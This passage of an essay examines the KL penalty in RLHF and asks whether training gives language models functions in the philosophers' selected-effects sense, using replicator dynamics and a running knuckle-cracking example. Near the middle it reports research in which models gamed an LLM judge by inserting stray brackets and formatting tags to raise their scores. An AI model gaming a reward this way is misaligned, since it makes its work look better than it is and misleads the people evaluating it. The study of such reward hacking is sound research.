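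The researchers gave several reasons for the penalty. It kept the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model scored reliably. In the style tasks, it also helped define the task, because people judged only the style of the continuations and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI measured the penalty against the fine-tuned model, which is still the usual choice. In the invented example, fine-tuning left M's probability at about 0.6. If fine-tuning had cut it to 0.2, the penalty would keep the policy near 0.2 and would not depend on the base model's 0.6.

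DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an exception. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, so the base model was presumably the initial reference model for the penalty. But the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the base model could have been the reference for less than 4% of training.

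The penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. At that setting, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the formula multiplies its relative odds by e^1000. GRPO rescales rewards, so the formula applies only loosely, but at the optimum a wrong answer would clearly have almost no probability wherever a right one was available. If a model trained this way stays close to its starting point, that is probably due more to the number and size of its training steps than to the optimum.

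Developers call this replacement of the anchor a reference reset. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changes any more. To fix this, developers make a recent copy of the policy the new reference and restart the optimizer (the part of the program that computes each update).

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives how repeatedly resetting the reference changes the optimum. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward/β), so the optimum after i rounds is the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/i towards the first reference. For the knuckle question with β = 1, M's probability falls over five rounds from 0.60 to 0.40, 0.21, 0.09, 0.04 and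 finally 0.01, which is where one round at β = 0.2 would have ended. Resets therefore limit how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. M stays six times as likely as D throughout, because no round gives either an advantage over the other.

Training results again differ from what the formula predicts. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. On Pythia 1B, the model for which they made the comparison, resetting the reference worked better than any single value of β they tried. Its summaries beat the human-written ones 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed reference, as judged by a separate reward model. Resets did not improve a larger model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They think resets help by leading the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. If so, two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce different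 models.

The KL penalty can also use a reference model so recent that it has no connection with pretraining. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments on models trained from scratch, which had no earlier model to serve as a reference. The penalty in these runs was instead towards the copy of the policy that had just written the training answers. It only stopped the policy from changing too fast, but without it, errors increased over the course of training when rewards were sparse.

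Many RLHF programs also have a separate limit on how much each round of updates can change the policy. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, sets this limit by clipping the ratio between the policy's new and old probabilities. He et al. instead penalize divergence from both the starting model and the current policy, which is mathematically the same as a single penalty for diverging from a blend of the two. Their method tied the policy less closely to the starting model than standard PPO did, and the policy did better in their test of helpfulness. Another language model judged that it beat the starting model 88% of the time, compared with 81% for standard PPO.

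### Where the penalty applies, and what pretraining text adds

The training program calculates the penalty only on the prompts in its training set. For InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, these were prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, and over 96% of the company's data was in English. If none of the prompts concerned knuckles, this stage did not compare the two models' answers about knuckles. Training on other prompts could still change those answers, and the penalty would affect that change only indirectly, by restraining the policy on those other prompts.

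The penalty's effect also depends on which answers the policy writes. At the optimum for β = 0.2, the policy gives answer D about twice in a thousand attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 answers per question, so at that rate a set would include D less than 4% of the time. Some programs reduce this problem by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the policy chose it, but they still do this only at points that the policy's own answers have reached.

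OpenAI tried something quite different alongside the penalty. Its researchers had found that reinforcement learning made their models worse on some public language benchmarks. To fix this, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains, they mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. The objective gained an extra term:

\+ γ · average log-probability of pretraining text

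where γ sets the strength of the term. This is the objective of pretraining itself, running at the same time as RLHF. The models that OpenAI called InstructGPT had both the KL penalty and this mixing, unless the paper specified otherwise.

The penalty compares the policy with a frozen model on the policy's own answers to customers' requests, while mixing compares the policy's predictions with text that people wrote, across the whole range of pretraining documents. Suppose the mix includes an old forum thread in which someone warns that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. Mixing trains the model to continue that thread as its author did. It doesn't directly train the model to give M to a customer who asks about knuckles, although it may have some effect on that answer because the model uses the same parameters for both.

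For a modern-history theorist, mixing is easier to count as renewing a model's functions than the KL penalty is. If next-token training can give a model functions at all, that training continues in a mixed run, so the functions have had no time to lapse. The KL penalty only compares the model with one that earlier training produced.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF made little difference to which answers OpenAI's human judges preferred. OpenAI also tested its models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The RLHF models were generally a little more truthful than GPT-3. The exception was a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with pretraining text mixed in, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. One small model is weak evidence that the text brought back human misconceptions.

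### Which recent recipes keep the penalty?

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether the penalty helps, and many have dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training such models, omits it. RLHF, according to *DAPO*, is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model. *DAPO* argues that this restriction is unnecessary for a model that learns to reason at length, because such a model moves far from the initial one anyway. The recipe also uses a rule to check whether the final answer is correct, which leaves less room for reward hacking than a trained reward model does.

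*Scaling Up RL* studies the same kind of training but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its recipe keeps the penalty, with resets, because it made training more stable and kept the model's answers varied. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. All of these reports date from 2025.

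DeepSeek took a middle position at the end of that year. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still uses a KL penalty, but the company found that different subjects benefit from different strengths, and that mathematics can go better with a weak penalty or none. It trained the model on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage. With penalty strengths that vary by subject, one model could stay close to its reference on some prompts and move freely away from it on others. Whether a penalty acts on a given behaviour may therefore depend on the subject.

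The reference model may also differ greatly from the base model. Before this stage, DeepSeek had trained separate specialist models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, then trained the final model on their output. If the reference was the final model at the start of this stage, as is usual, the penalty preserved behavior that came partly from the earlier reinforcement learning.

Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest why developers reach different conclusions. They trained small models on school mathematics problems, once with a program checking the answers and once with another language model judging them. With the program, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 52% of the test problems without a penalty and 44% with one. The penalty made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the language model as judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5%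 before training to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. Models had learned to get high scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and formatting tags. RLHF resembles the case with the judge, since its reward also comes from a model whose errors the policy can exploit.

Even there, another method may be able to replace the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also tried gradient regularization, which uses no reference model and steers training towards solutions where small changes in the parameters have little effect on the reward. On the mathematics problems with a judge, it raised the larger model's accuracy to 67.8%. In an RLHF experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with gradient regularization won 59% of comparisons with reference answers, against 53% with the KL penalty and 44% with neither. These models are small by current standards, and the results may not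 carry over to large ones. But they show that a developer can prevent some reward hacking in RLHF without penalizing the policy for departing from an earlier model.

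## Can training give a model functions, and which would pretraining give?

The KL penalty can renew a language model's functions only if pretraining gave it some. Theories of function deal mostly with organs and habits that spread because animals with them left more offspring, and language models do not reproduce. Philosophers disagree about whether training can give anything a function, and those who think it can disagree about which functions pretraining gives.

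### Selection without offspring

Garson's generalised selected-effects theory doesn't require reproduction. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. "Differential" means that the trait either left more copies than its rivals or lasted while they disappeared.

One of Garson's main examples is the developing brain. Young animals grow more connections between nerve cells than they keep. Some connections survive because of the signals they carry, while competing ones nearby wither. Garson thinks surviving in this way is enough to give a connection a function, even though it makes no copies of itself.

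According to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Garson's main argument is that the reasons for accepting the traditional theory support the generalised one equally well, which makes the restriction to reproduction arbitrary. Garson concedes that Millikan's older theory might also give functions to traits that are new in an individual's lifetime, by deriving them from the functions of whatever mechanism produced the trait. For a language model, that derivation would presumably lead back to the people who built the training program. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) takes a similar view, that functions come from the intentions of designers and users.

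Dropping reproduction risks giving functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks that being hard is what they are for. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense. Neighbouring nerve connections affect one another's chances of surviving, whereas a soft rock wears away at the same rate whatever rocks are around it. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat objects to this reply because so much now depends on what makes a collection of things a population. On some beaches a hard rock probably shelters the rocks behind it from the waves, and it would be odd if that were enough to give its hardness a function.

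The objection matters here because it isn't obvious what the population would be in training, where there is only one model. But each question has many possible answers, and they compete. A beach has room for both kinds of rock, but the model gives only one answer at a time, so anything that makes C more likely must make some other answer less likely. By Garson's test, the answers to a question look more like nerve connections than like rocks. Someone who thinks a population must consist of separate physical things will not accept this, since the "members" here are only tendencies of one system.

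### Training changes a model in a chosen direction

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a kind of selection. They claim that language models meet five conditions philosophers have placed on mental representation, one of which is that a representation must result from a selective process. Arrangements of parameters that reduce a model's prediction error are more likely to persist, just as biological traits that enhance fitness are. Goldstein and Levinstein infer that the function of such an arrangement is its role in reducing that error.

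Goldstein and Levinstein concede one important difference between evolution and training. Mutations occur at random and selection then sorts the good from the bad, whereas in training the program works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves it that way. They don't think this matters because in both cases, they say, an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

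This seems too quick, at least for theories that require selection in the strict sense, where some variants did better than others. A writer can improve a sentence by correcting it, without choosing between rival drafts, and training may improve a model in the same way. If every change is an improvement, there is no need to select the better variants.

Whether there are variants depends on where one looks. The model has only one setting of its parameters at a time, and the program never compares it with a rival setting. But at every point in a text the model gives some probability to a great many tokens, and pretraining does treat these as rivals. Suppose, to keep things simple, that M, C and D are single tokens. The model calculates their probabilities from a score for each. When a passage in the training text goes on with M, the standard update pushes the scores as follows:

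- M's score goes up by η · (1 − M's probability);
- every other token's score goes down by η · its own probability.

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. If M, C and D have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the passage continues with M, then M gets a push of +0.4η, C of −0.3η and D of −0.1η. If the passage continues with C instead, M gets a push of −0.6η.

Now suppose that six passages in ten go on with M. The average push on M is then η · (0.6 − M's probability). It is zero when the probability is exactly 0.6. If M's probability drifts down to 0.5, further training pushes it back up, and if it climbs to 0.7, further training pushes it down. (In a real model the same parameters also serve other texts, so the push on any one score is only approximate.)

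The mixture of Hawks and Doves settles at a stable balance in a similar way. So if pretraining is selection among tokens, Griffiths's question about M has a clear answer when pretraining ends. M's probability is 0.6 rather than zero because six in ten writers wrote M. While pretraining continues, it also maintains this probability by correcting drift in either direction.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) draws a second formal parallel from simple models of reinforcement learning. In these models, the learner picks a response at random, with probability proportional to the response's weight. If the response succeeds, its weight increases. This becomes a model of evolution if we read the weights as the numbers of animals that behave in each way, and success as offspring.

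Suppose M, C and D have weights of 6, 3 and 1, and a response's weight rises by 1 each time it succeeds. If only C ever succeeds, the weights after ten successes are 6, 13 and 1. C's probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.65, and M's has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. M's weight hasn't changed; M is less likely only because C's weight grew. In the same way, an animal type can become rare without any of its members faring worse than before.

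The parallel fits RLHF better than next-token prediction, to which Grzankowski and colleagues apply it. The learner in their model has to try a response to find out whether it works, and in RLHF a language model has to produce a response before it can be scored. Pretraining adjusts the probability of every token, whether or not the language model would have produced it, unlike natural selection, which can act only on variants that occur.

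### Is learning enough?

One could also appeal to learning instead of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) did this when they first addressed the subject, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The paper discusses whether a language model's internal states and outputs can be about things in the world in their own right, or only because people interpret them that way. They thought it was clearer that models undergo something like learning than that they undergo selection. Citing the philosopher Nicholas Shea, they added that learning alone may be enough on some of the leading theories.

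Shea's theory counts learning from feedback, alongside natural selection, as a process that can stabilise what a system does and so give it a function. This leaves the problem of the man gripping the electrified pole, whose grip persists because of one of its own effects. Shea also requires the system to produce the outcome in varied circumstances and from varied starting points. That excludes the man's grip, but arguably not a model that answers a question correctly when it is worded in twenty different ways.

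Coelho Mollo and Millière have since put the point differently. In a 2025 revision they described training as "a form of selection – through learning", and the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), makes a history of selection one of its two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. In a blog post on the paper, they say that a state must have been selected "through evolution, learning, or training". Their view is now closer to Garson's than to their earlier one. The difficulty about directed change remains, however, because calling learning a form of selection doesn't show that learning involves rivals.

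The choice affects what would count as maintaining a function. If learning from feedback is enough to give a model functions, maintaining them presumably means continued feedback, and it matters less whether there were any worse variants to remove. Under Godfrey-Smith's definition, a language model may have no functions, because his first clause requires that members of a family copy their properties from earlier members. Even if each update counts as making a slightly altered copy of the previous model, there is no competition, because each model has exactly one successor.

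### What would have the function?

So far M has stood for several things: a type of answer, a disposition to give that answer, and something inside the model that helps produce it.

A particular answer is gone once the model has written it, so training can't retain it. Answers of the same type recur, and we can ask how often, as we can with Dove behaviour. But these answers all come from the same parameters, and later ones aren't copies of earlier ones.

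A disposition is a better candidate. The disposition to give M when someone asks about knuckles can last through thousands of updates, grow stronger or weaker, and be partly or wholly replaced by the disposition to give C. This is retention in Garson's sense. Both the reward and the KL penalty also act on dispositions.

Most philosophers who have written about language models have in mind something more internal than a model's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein are interested in activations, the temporary patterns of numbers inside a model as it processes a text, rather than parameters, which stay the same from one text to the next. Researchers often find that a particular direction in the space of activations correlates with a particular feature of the text. These directions resemble organs more than answers do, because one direction may contribute to many different answers.

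Goldstein and Levinstein report an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues that comes close to showing competition at this level. They trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised the problems it had seen, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it did well on new problems too, because it had developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. It then lost the memorised solutions.

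Here two mechanisms existed in the same network, and only the general method lasted. Both gave correct answers on the training problems, so accuracy on those problems can't by itself explain this outcome. Even when a network clearly contains competing mechanisms, it may take further work to find out which effect caused one to last and the other to disappear.

A conclusion about the model's disposition to give M doesn't carry over to a feature that helps produce M, or the reverse. Suppose pretraining gave the model a feature that tracks what people commonly believe about joints. Before RLHF, the feature helps the model produce M. Afterwards, it may help the model write "contrary to popular belief" and then give C. The feature would have survived with a new use, much as baring the teeth survived as an expression of anger, while the disposition to give M declined.

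### What pretraining may have selected for

The obvious candidate for a function that pretraining gives is predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the proximate function of a language model. Its standard of success lies entirely within language, since the model only has to predict the right token reliably enough. On this view, if six writers in ten wrote M, a disposition to give M with a probability of 0.6 is working properly, even though M is false. A model that always gave C would be worse at predicting the next token.

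Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by Thomas McCoy and colleagues that starts from the function of predicting tokens and shows how strongly the statistics of the training text shape a model's behaviour. They reply that these findings are compatible with models having other functions as well. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that prediction leaves too much unexplained. They imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The fact that both predict tokens doesn't tell us why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg.

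Their example shows that "predicts the next token" is a poor explanation of any particular ability. It doesn't quite show that the models have further functions, because a selected-effects theorist could say that both models have the same function and learned it from different texts.

#### Tasks that help with prediction

A stronger argument for further functions starts from what a model has to do to predict well. Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing discs on a 64-square grid and capture each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It still produced mostly legal moves, and the researchers wanted to know how.

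The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The activations therefore contained this information, but the model might not have been using it, so the researchers changed the activations directly to test this. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model encodes squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

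Memorisation doesn't explain this well, because there are far too many possible games. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein also report that a model trained on games with only three of these openings did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain why prediction might favour internal states like these. Each situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation takes up much less of a model's capacity than memorising the descriptions. They conclude that tracking the board became a function of those states because it helped the model predict legal moves.

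The interventions show that the board-tracking states contribute to prediction now. To show that training kept the states because of that contribution, researchers would have to follow them through training, as was done with modular addition. It is still reasonable to infer that training kept them for this reason, because it is hard to see how else such a well-organised system could have arisen in a model trained on lists of moves.

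Coelho Mollo and Millière are cautious about extending this point beyond games, and expect pretraining to produce functions of this kind only in limited domains. A game has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, which ordinary text lacks. Health advice is unlikely to be one of these domains. When people's beliefs about knuckles differ from what happens in the joint, their beliefs are a better guide to what they will write.

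The board-tracking function depends on prediction, because training favoured tracking as a means of predicting moves. If later training stopped rewarding such predictions, tracking the board could keep its function only if it became useful for something else.

#### Functions that the words already had

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* considers the language a model uses rather than what happens inside it. It argues that a model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states, because the meaning of words depends on a linguistic system that predates the model. One of the two theories it applies is Millikan's.

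Millikan holds that words and grammatical forms have functions for much the same reason that hearts do. People keep using the word "arthritis" because it has helped them communicate about arthritis. The sentence form we use for plain statements survives because it gives hearers true beliefs often enough. If it never did, hearers would stop listening, and speakers would have no reason to use it.

A language model reproduces these forms because it was trained on human text. An ant's trail in the sand might happen to spell out a sentence, but earlier uses of the words would have played no part in producing it.

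This gives a third candidate for M's function, which differs from the others because the selection takes place among human speakers. That selection is still going on, so a modern-history theorist needn't worry that the function ended with pretraining, and the KL penalty isn't needed to renew it. On this account M fails to perform its function, because M is a statement and statements have the function of conveying truths. But that function belongs to the words. A misprinted railway timetable contains meaningful words and false statements, but these don't show what the printing press was for. Similarly, Millikan's theory can imply that M is a defective statement without explaining why the model is disposed to make it.

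### What later training adds

Besides proximate functions, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe "ultimate" functions, which are the broader goals that a model achieves by predicting tokens, such as accurately describing some state of affairs. The term covers two different relations. When a chatbot answers a question, producing tokens is a means to telling the truth, so the ultimate function is the goal of the proximate one. This is not so in Othello-GPT, where tracking the board is a means to predicting tokens.

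Coelho Mollo and Millière think that RLHF and similar methods are the clearest source of truth-telling functions. Their example uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In the example, judges compare two answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. They argue that internal states carrying information about the world will survive this training because they help the model give accurate answers, and that the states thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts.

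A model needn't be very accurate for training to give its states functions. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them less than missing a real predator, and the states that cause these reactions still have the function of indicating predators. Whether a model's states have such a function depends on why training kept them. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to training that includes accuracy among its criteria, and to subjects where that training has emphasised accuracy.

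They also mention that direct preference optimisation, like RLHF, keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but their argument about functions doesn't depend on this. In the blog post, however, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states "persist through this further training" because they help to produce true answers. This makes fine-tuning sound like maintenance selection, in which later training keeps the useful states that pretraining built.

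On the knuckle question, their account gives the truth-telling function to whatever lies behind C. Its implication for M is less clear. If judges preferred C, training weakened the disposition to give M, so that disposition can't have survived because of accuracy. But a feature that contributes to both answers could still have a truth-telling function and fail to perform it whenever the model gives M.

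*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* reaches a similar view of RLHF. Two more recent works dispute it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current models struggle to meet the requirement of a history of selection. It concludes that a pretrained model's internal features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in texts and in annotators' judgements. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection to the world is at issue, but holds that training selects models for linguistic adequacy and that any link they have to the world comes from the human raters.

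The dispute is about cases in which the raters are wrong. If most of them believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, they will prefer M, and training will reward it because the training program receives only their choice. So it seems more accurate to say that RLHF favours what raters believe to be true.

But biology has the same problem. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the toad, which snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are presumably food. The toad also responds to a stand-in, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether its perceptual states represent prey or only small, dark, moving things. Anyone who thinks they represent prey has a reason to side with Coelho Mollo and Millière. The case against Coelho Mollo and Millière is stronger on subjects where raters share a misconception, because there the stand-in misleads consistently rather than occasionally.

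Both sides agree that later training changes what the model's states are for. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a new use alone doesn't change a thing's function, but developing the thing further for that use does. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it as a toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40 was developed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer doesn't seem to have changed the basic product to make it a better lubricant, so Grzankowski and colleagues think it is still only a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

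Grzankowski and colleagues conclude from this that a language model is more than a next-token predictor. Their example suggests a stronger conclusion. They say that Play-Doh is now a toy and not a wallpaper cleaner, so it lost its old function as well as gaining a new one. If RLHF changes a language model's function in the same way, the resulting model no longer has the function of predicting text.

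The makers of Play-Doh could change it in any way that children liked, but RLHF with a KL penalty is more like a toy factory that has to pay a fine whenever a new batch departs from the wallpaper cleaner's formula. The product might still clean wallpaper quite well. By Grzankowski and colleagues' test, however, cleaning would still be one of its functions only if paying the fine amounted to developing the product as a cleaner, and a factory could pay the fine for years without anyone checking whether the product still cleaned.

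## Is the penalty's pressure a form of selection?

Selection, accurate copying and physical limits on what is possible can all keep things as they are, but on the modern-history definitions the last two do not sustain a function by themselves. Which of the three the KL penalty resembles depends on how it changes a policy's probabilities. Biologists and machine-learning researchers have published the equations needed to compare them.

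### Variation, inheritance and fitness

Natural selection needs heritable variation that affects fitness. In RLHF, the obvious candidates for variants are the different answers a policy generates for one prompt. These answers usually vary enough. If the policy gives answers M, C and D with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, fewer than one in 3,000 sets of 16 answers will contain only one distinct answer. Variation shrinks as the policy becomes more predictable. If one answer has a probability of 0.99, about 85% of such sets contain only that answer.

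The penalty also makes some answers more successful than others. It adjusts each answer's score according to how far the policy has moved from the reference model on that answer, so two answers with the same reward can get different scores, and training favours the higher-scoring one.

Inheritance is harder to find, because an answer has no offspring. Okasha (2022) discusses a similar difficulty about animals in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*. In the simplest version of the Hawk–Dove game, each animal either always fights (a Hawk) or never does (a Dove). In another version, an animal inherits a probability of fighting, and chance decides whether it fights at each encounter. An animal that fights today might descend entirely from animals that happened never to fight. If a trait's function has to be something the trait did in the animal's own ancestors, fighting has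 no function in this animal, which seems wrong.

Okasha proposes a small repair to the theory so that it considers the whole ancestral population, not only direct ancestors. He thinks the theory needs this repair anyway. Young *Daphnia*, which are small freshwater crustaceans, grow teeth on their necks if they detect chemical traces of predators. The teeth protect them even if none of their direct ancestors met a predator and grew any.

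A policy resembles the animal that inherits a probability. Its answers disappear, but its probabilities carry over from one update to the next, adjusted according to how the answers scored. On Garson's view that retention is enough for selection, we can treat the competing answers as the population. But if selection requires real copies, neither the penalty nor the reward meets that requirement.

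### The penalty as part of an answer's fitness

The replicator equation is a standard model of selection. If p_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i, and f_i is that type's fitness, then

rate of change of p_i = p_i · (f_i − average fitness)

where the average weights each type by its share. Types that do better than average become more common. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) lists the assumptions behind it: individuals reproduce asexually in proportion to their fitness, offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and the population is so large that chance averages out.

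To apply the equation to RLHF, let p_i be the policy's probability for answer i and q_i the reference model's. Training tries to maximize

Σ p_i · r_i − β · Σ p_i · log(p_i/q_i)

A small increase in p_i changes this total by r_i − β log(p_i/q_i) − β for each unit of probability added. The last β is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare an answer with the average. That leaves an effective fitness of

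f_i = r_i − β log(p_i/q_i)

The probabilities then follow the replicator equation exactly if training uses the natural gradient, in which each small step improves the objective as much as possible for a given KL divergence from the current policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for the penalty and describes its effect as a restoring force. An older paper, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), similarly shows that a KL penalty is equivalent to an opponent who changes the reward for each action by an amount proportional to the logarithm of p_i/q_i.

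To isolate the penalty's effect, suppose all three answers about knuckles earn a reward of 0 and β is 1. Suppose also that chance, or training on other prompts, has moved the policy's probabilities for them from the reference values to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Answer | Policy | Reference | Effective fitness | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (misconception) | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.41 | +0.23 |
| C (correct) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.05 |
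| D ("I don't know") | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.28 |

The average fitness is −0.17. M rises and D falls, both towards their reference probabilities. C already has its reference probability, but it rises anyway because D's overrepresentation keeps the average below C's fitness of 0. C climbs to about 0.31, then falls back as M and D approach theirs.

The penalty exerts no force when the policy matches the reference, because every ratio p_i/q_i is then 1 and every logarithm is 0. But the reward usually keeps the policy away from the reference. If the reward is 1 for C and 0 for the others, perfect training with β = 1 ends at about 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07, by the earlier formula. At that point the reward still pushes M's probability down at a rate of 0.21, and the penalty pushes it up at the same rate. Unlike a trait that persists because nothing has disturbed it, M's probability holds steady only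 because these two forces cancel, and it would fall without the penalty.

### How well the equation fits real training

The replicator equation is exact only if training follows the natural gradient and adjusts a table of probabilities in which each prompt has its own entries. In the drift example, ordinary gradient ascent on the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities gives rates of +0.08, +0.01 and −0.09, which have the same signs as the equation's rates but different magnitudes. A real network also shares its parameters across prompts, which the equation ignores.

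Rad and colleagues find a larger discrepancy for GRPO. Under the replicator equation, two correct answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. Under GRPO without a penalty, the answer that was more common at the start increases its share until it takes over. They therefore describe GRPO as replicator-style and do not claim that it follows the equation exactly.

They also compare the effect of sampling to genetic drift, the random change in a population's make-up from one generation to the next. GRPO estimates an answer's success from a small set of answers, so its updates fluctuate around the average. The size of the fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers in the set. If M has a probability of 0.6, its share will typically be off by about 12 percentage points in a set of 16 answers and about 6 in a set of 64.

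Rad and colleagues mostly analyze graders that make mistakes. Wrong answers die out if the grader passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, and take over if it passes wrong ones more often. They confirmed this switch by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while corrupting its rewards. Their account of the KL penalty is a derivation, which implies that even a weak penalty stops wrong answers from taking over completely when the grader is misleading.

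Their formulas also show that much depends on what one treats as a variant. If the penalty applied only to the total probability of wrong answers, it would be zero and would not change the policy, because M and D together have a probability of 0.7 both under the reference model and after the drift. The usual penalty compares individual answers, and for the same drift their formula gives the wrong answers a combined rate of −0.05, which matches the +0.05 for C.

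### A score for likelihood and a bonus for variety

The penalty's contribution to fitness has two parts. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the whole objective as the average of

reward + β log q_i − β log p_i

The middle term is higher for answers that are more likely under the reference model. The last term is a bonus for answers that the policy seldom gives. The bonus, averaged over the policy's answers, equals β times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability.

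With rewards of 0, the likelihood score alone would raise M's probability to 1, because the reference model gives M the highest probability. The bonus alone would give each answer a probability of one third. Together they lead to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the drift example, M gets −0.51 from the likelihood score and +0.92 from the bonus, while D gets −2.30 and +1.20.

The likelihood score looks like ordinary selection because it gives the answers a fixed ranking. It is less clear whether the bonus is also selection. Researchers who study learning in games usually call a term of this kind mutation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) does so for Boltzmann Q-learning, in which players choose actions with probabilities that depend on each action's past rewards. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets the same equations as selection plus mutation, or as exploitation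 plus exploration. If the bonus is mutation, M would predominate at the reference because it is the fittest answer, and C and D would survive because mutation kept producing them.

The resemblance to mutation ends when a type disappears. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (2016) points out that a finite population with true mutation never loses a type for good, whereas one with only the entropy term can. Suppose that the policy has stopped giving D and now gives M two thirds of the time and C one third. Both are 1.11 times as likely as under the reference model, so their fitness is equal and the policy stays as it is, without D. Mutation would bring D back, but a bonus for rarity can only go to answers that the policy still gives. (A language model gives every answer some probability, but an answer with a probability of one in a billion will not turn up in training.) So the bonus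 seems closer to selection in favour of rare types than to mutation.

### When the divergence runs the other way

In KL(q ‖ p), where the two models have swapped places, the weights come from the reference model. A small increase in p_i then improves the objective by β · q_i/p_i, and the average of q_i/p_i over the policy's answers is 1. The replicator equation becomes

rate of change of p_i = β · p_i · (q_i/p_i − 1) = β · (q_i − p_i)

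For the drifted policy, the rates are +0.2, 0 and −0.2. C no longer changes, and D would return at a rate of 0.1 if it had disappeared.

In biology, mutation and migration take this form. If a tenth of the animals of every type leave an island each year and the same number arrive from the mainland, the island comes to resemble the mainland, although no type does better than another. *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki, 2022) adds such a term to the replicator equation, with a reference strategy in the role of the mainland. In simulations of a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the term made the players' strategies settle down instead of cycling endlessly. To reach the game's true equilibrium, Abe and colleagues also copied the current strategy into the reference at intervals, much as developers of language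 models reset their reference model.

On any modern-history theory, a trait that persists only through immigration has no function. The direction of the divergence therefore matters, and the textbook penalty, KL(p ‖ q), has the direction that fits selection rather than immigration.

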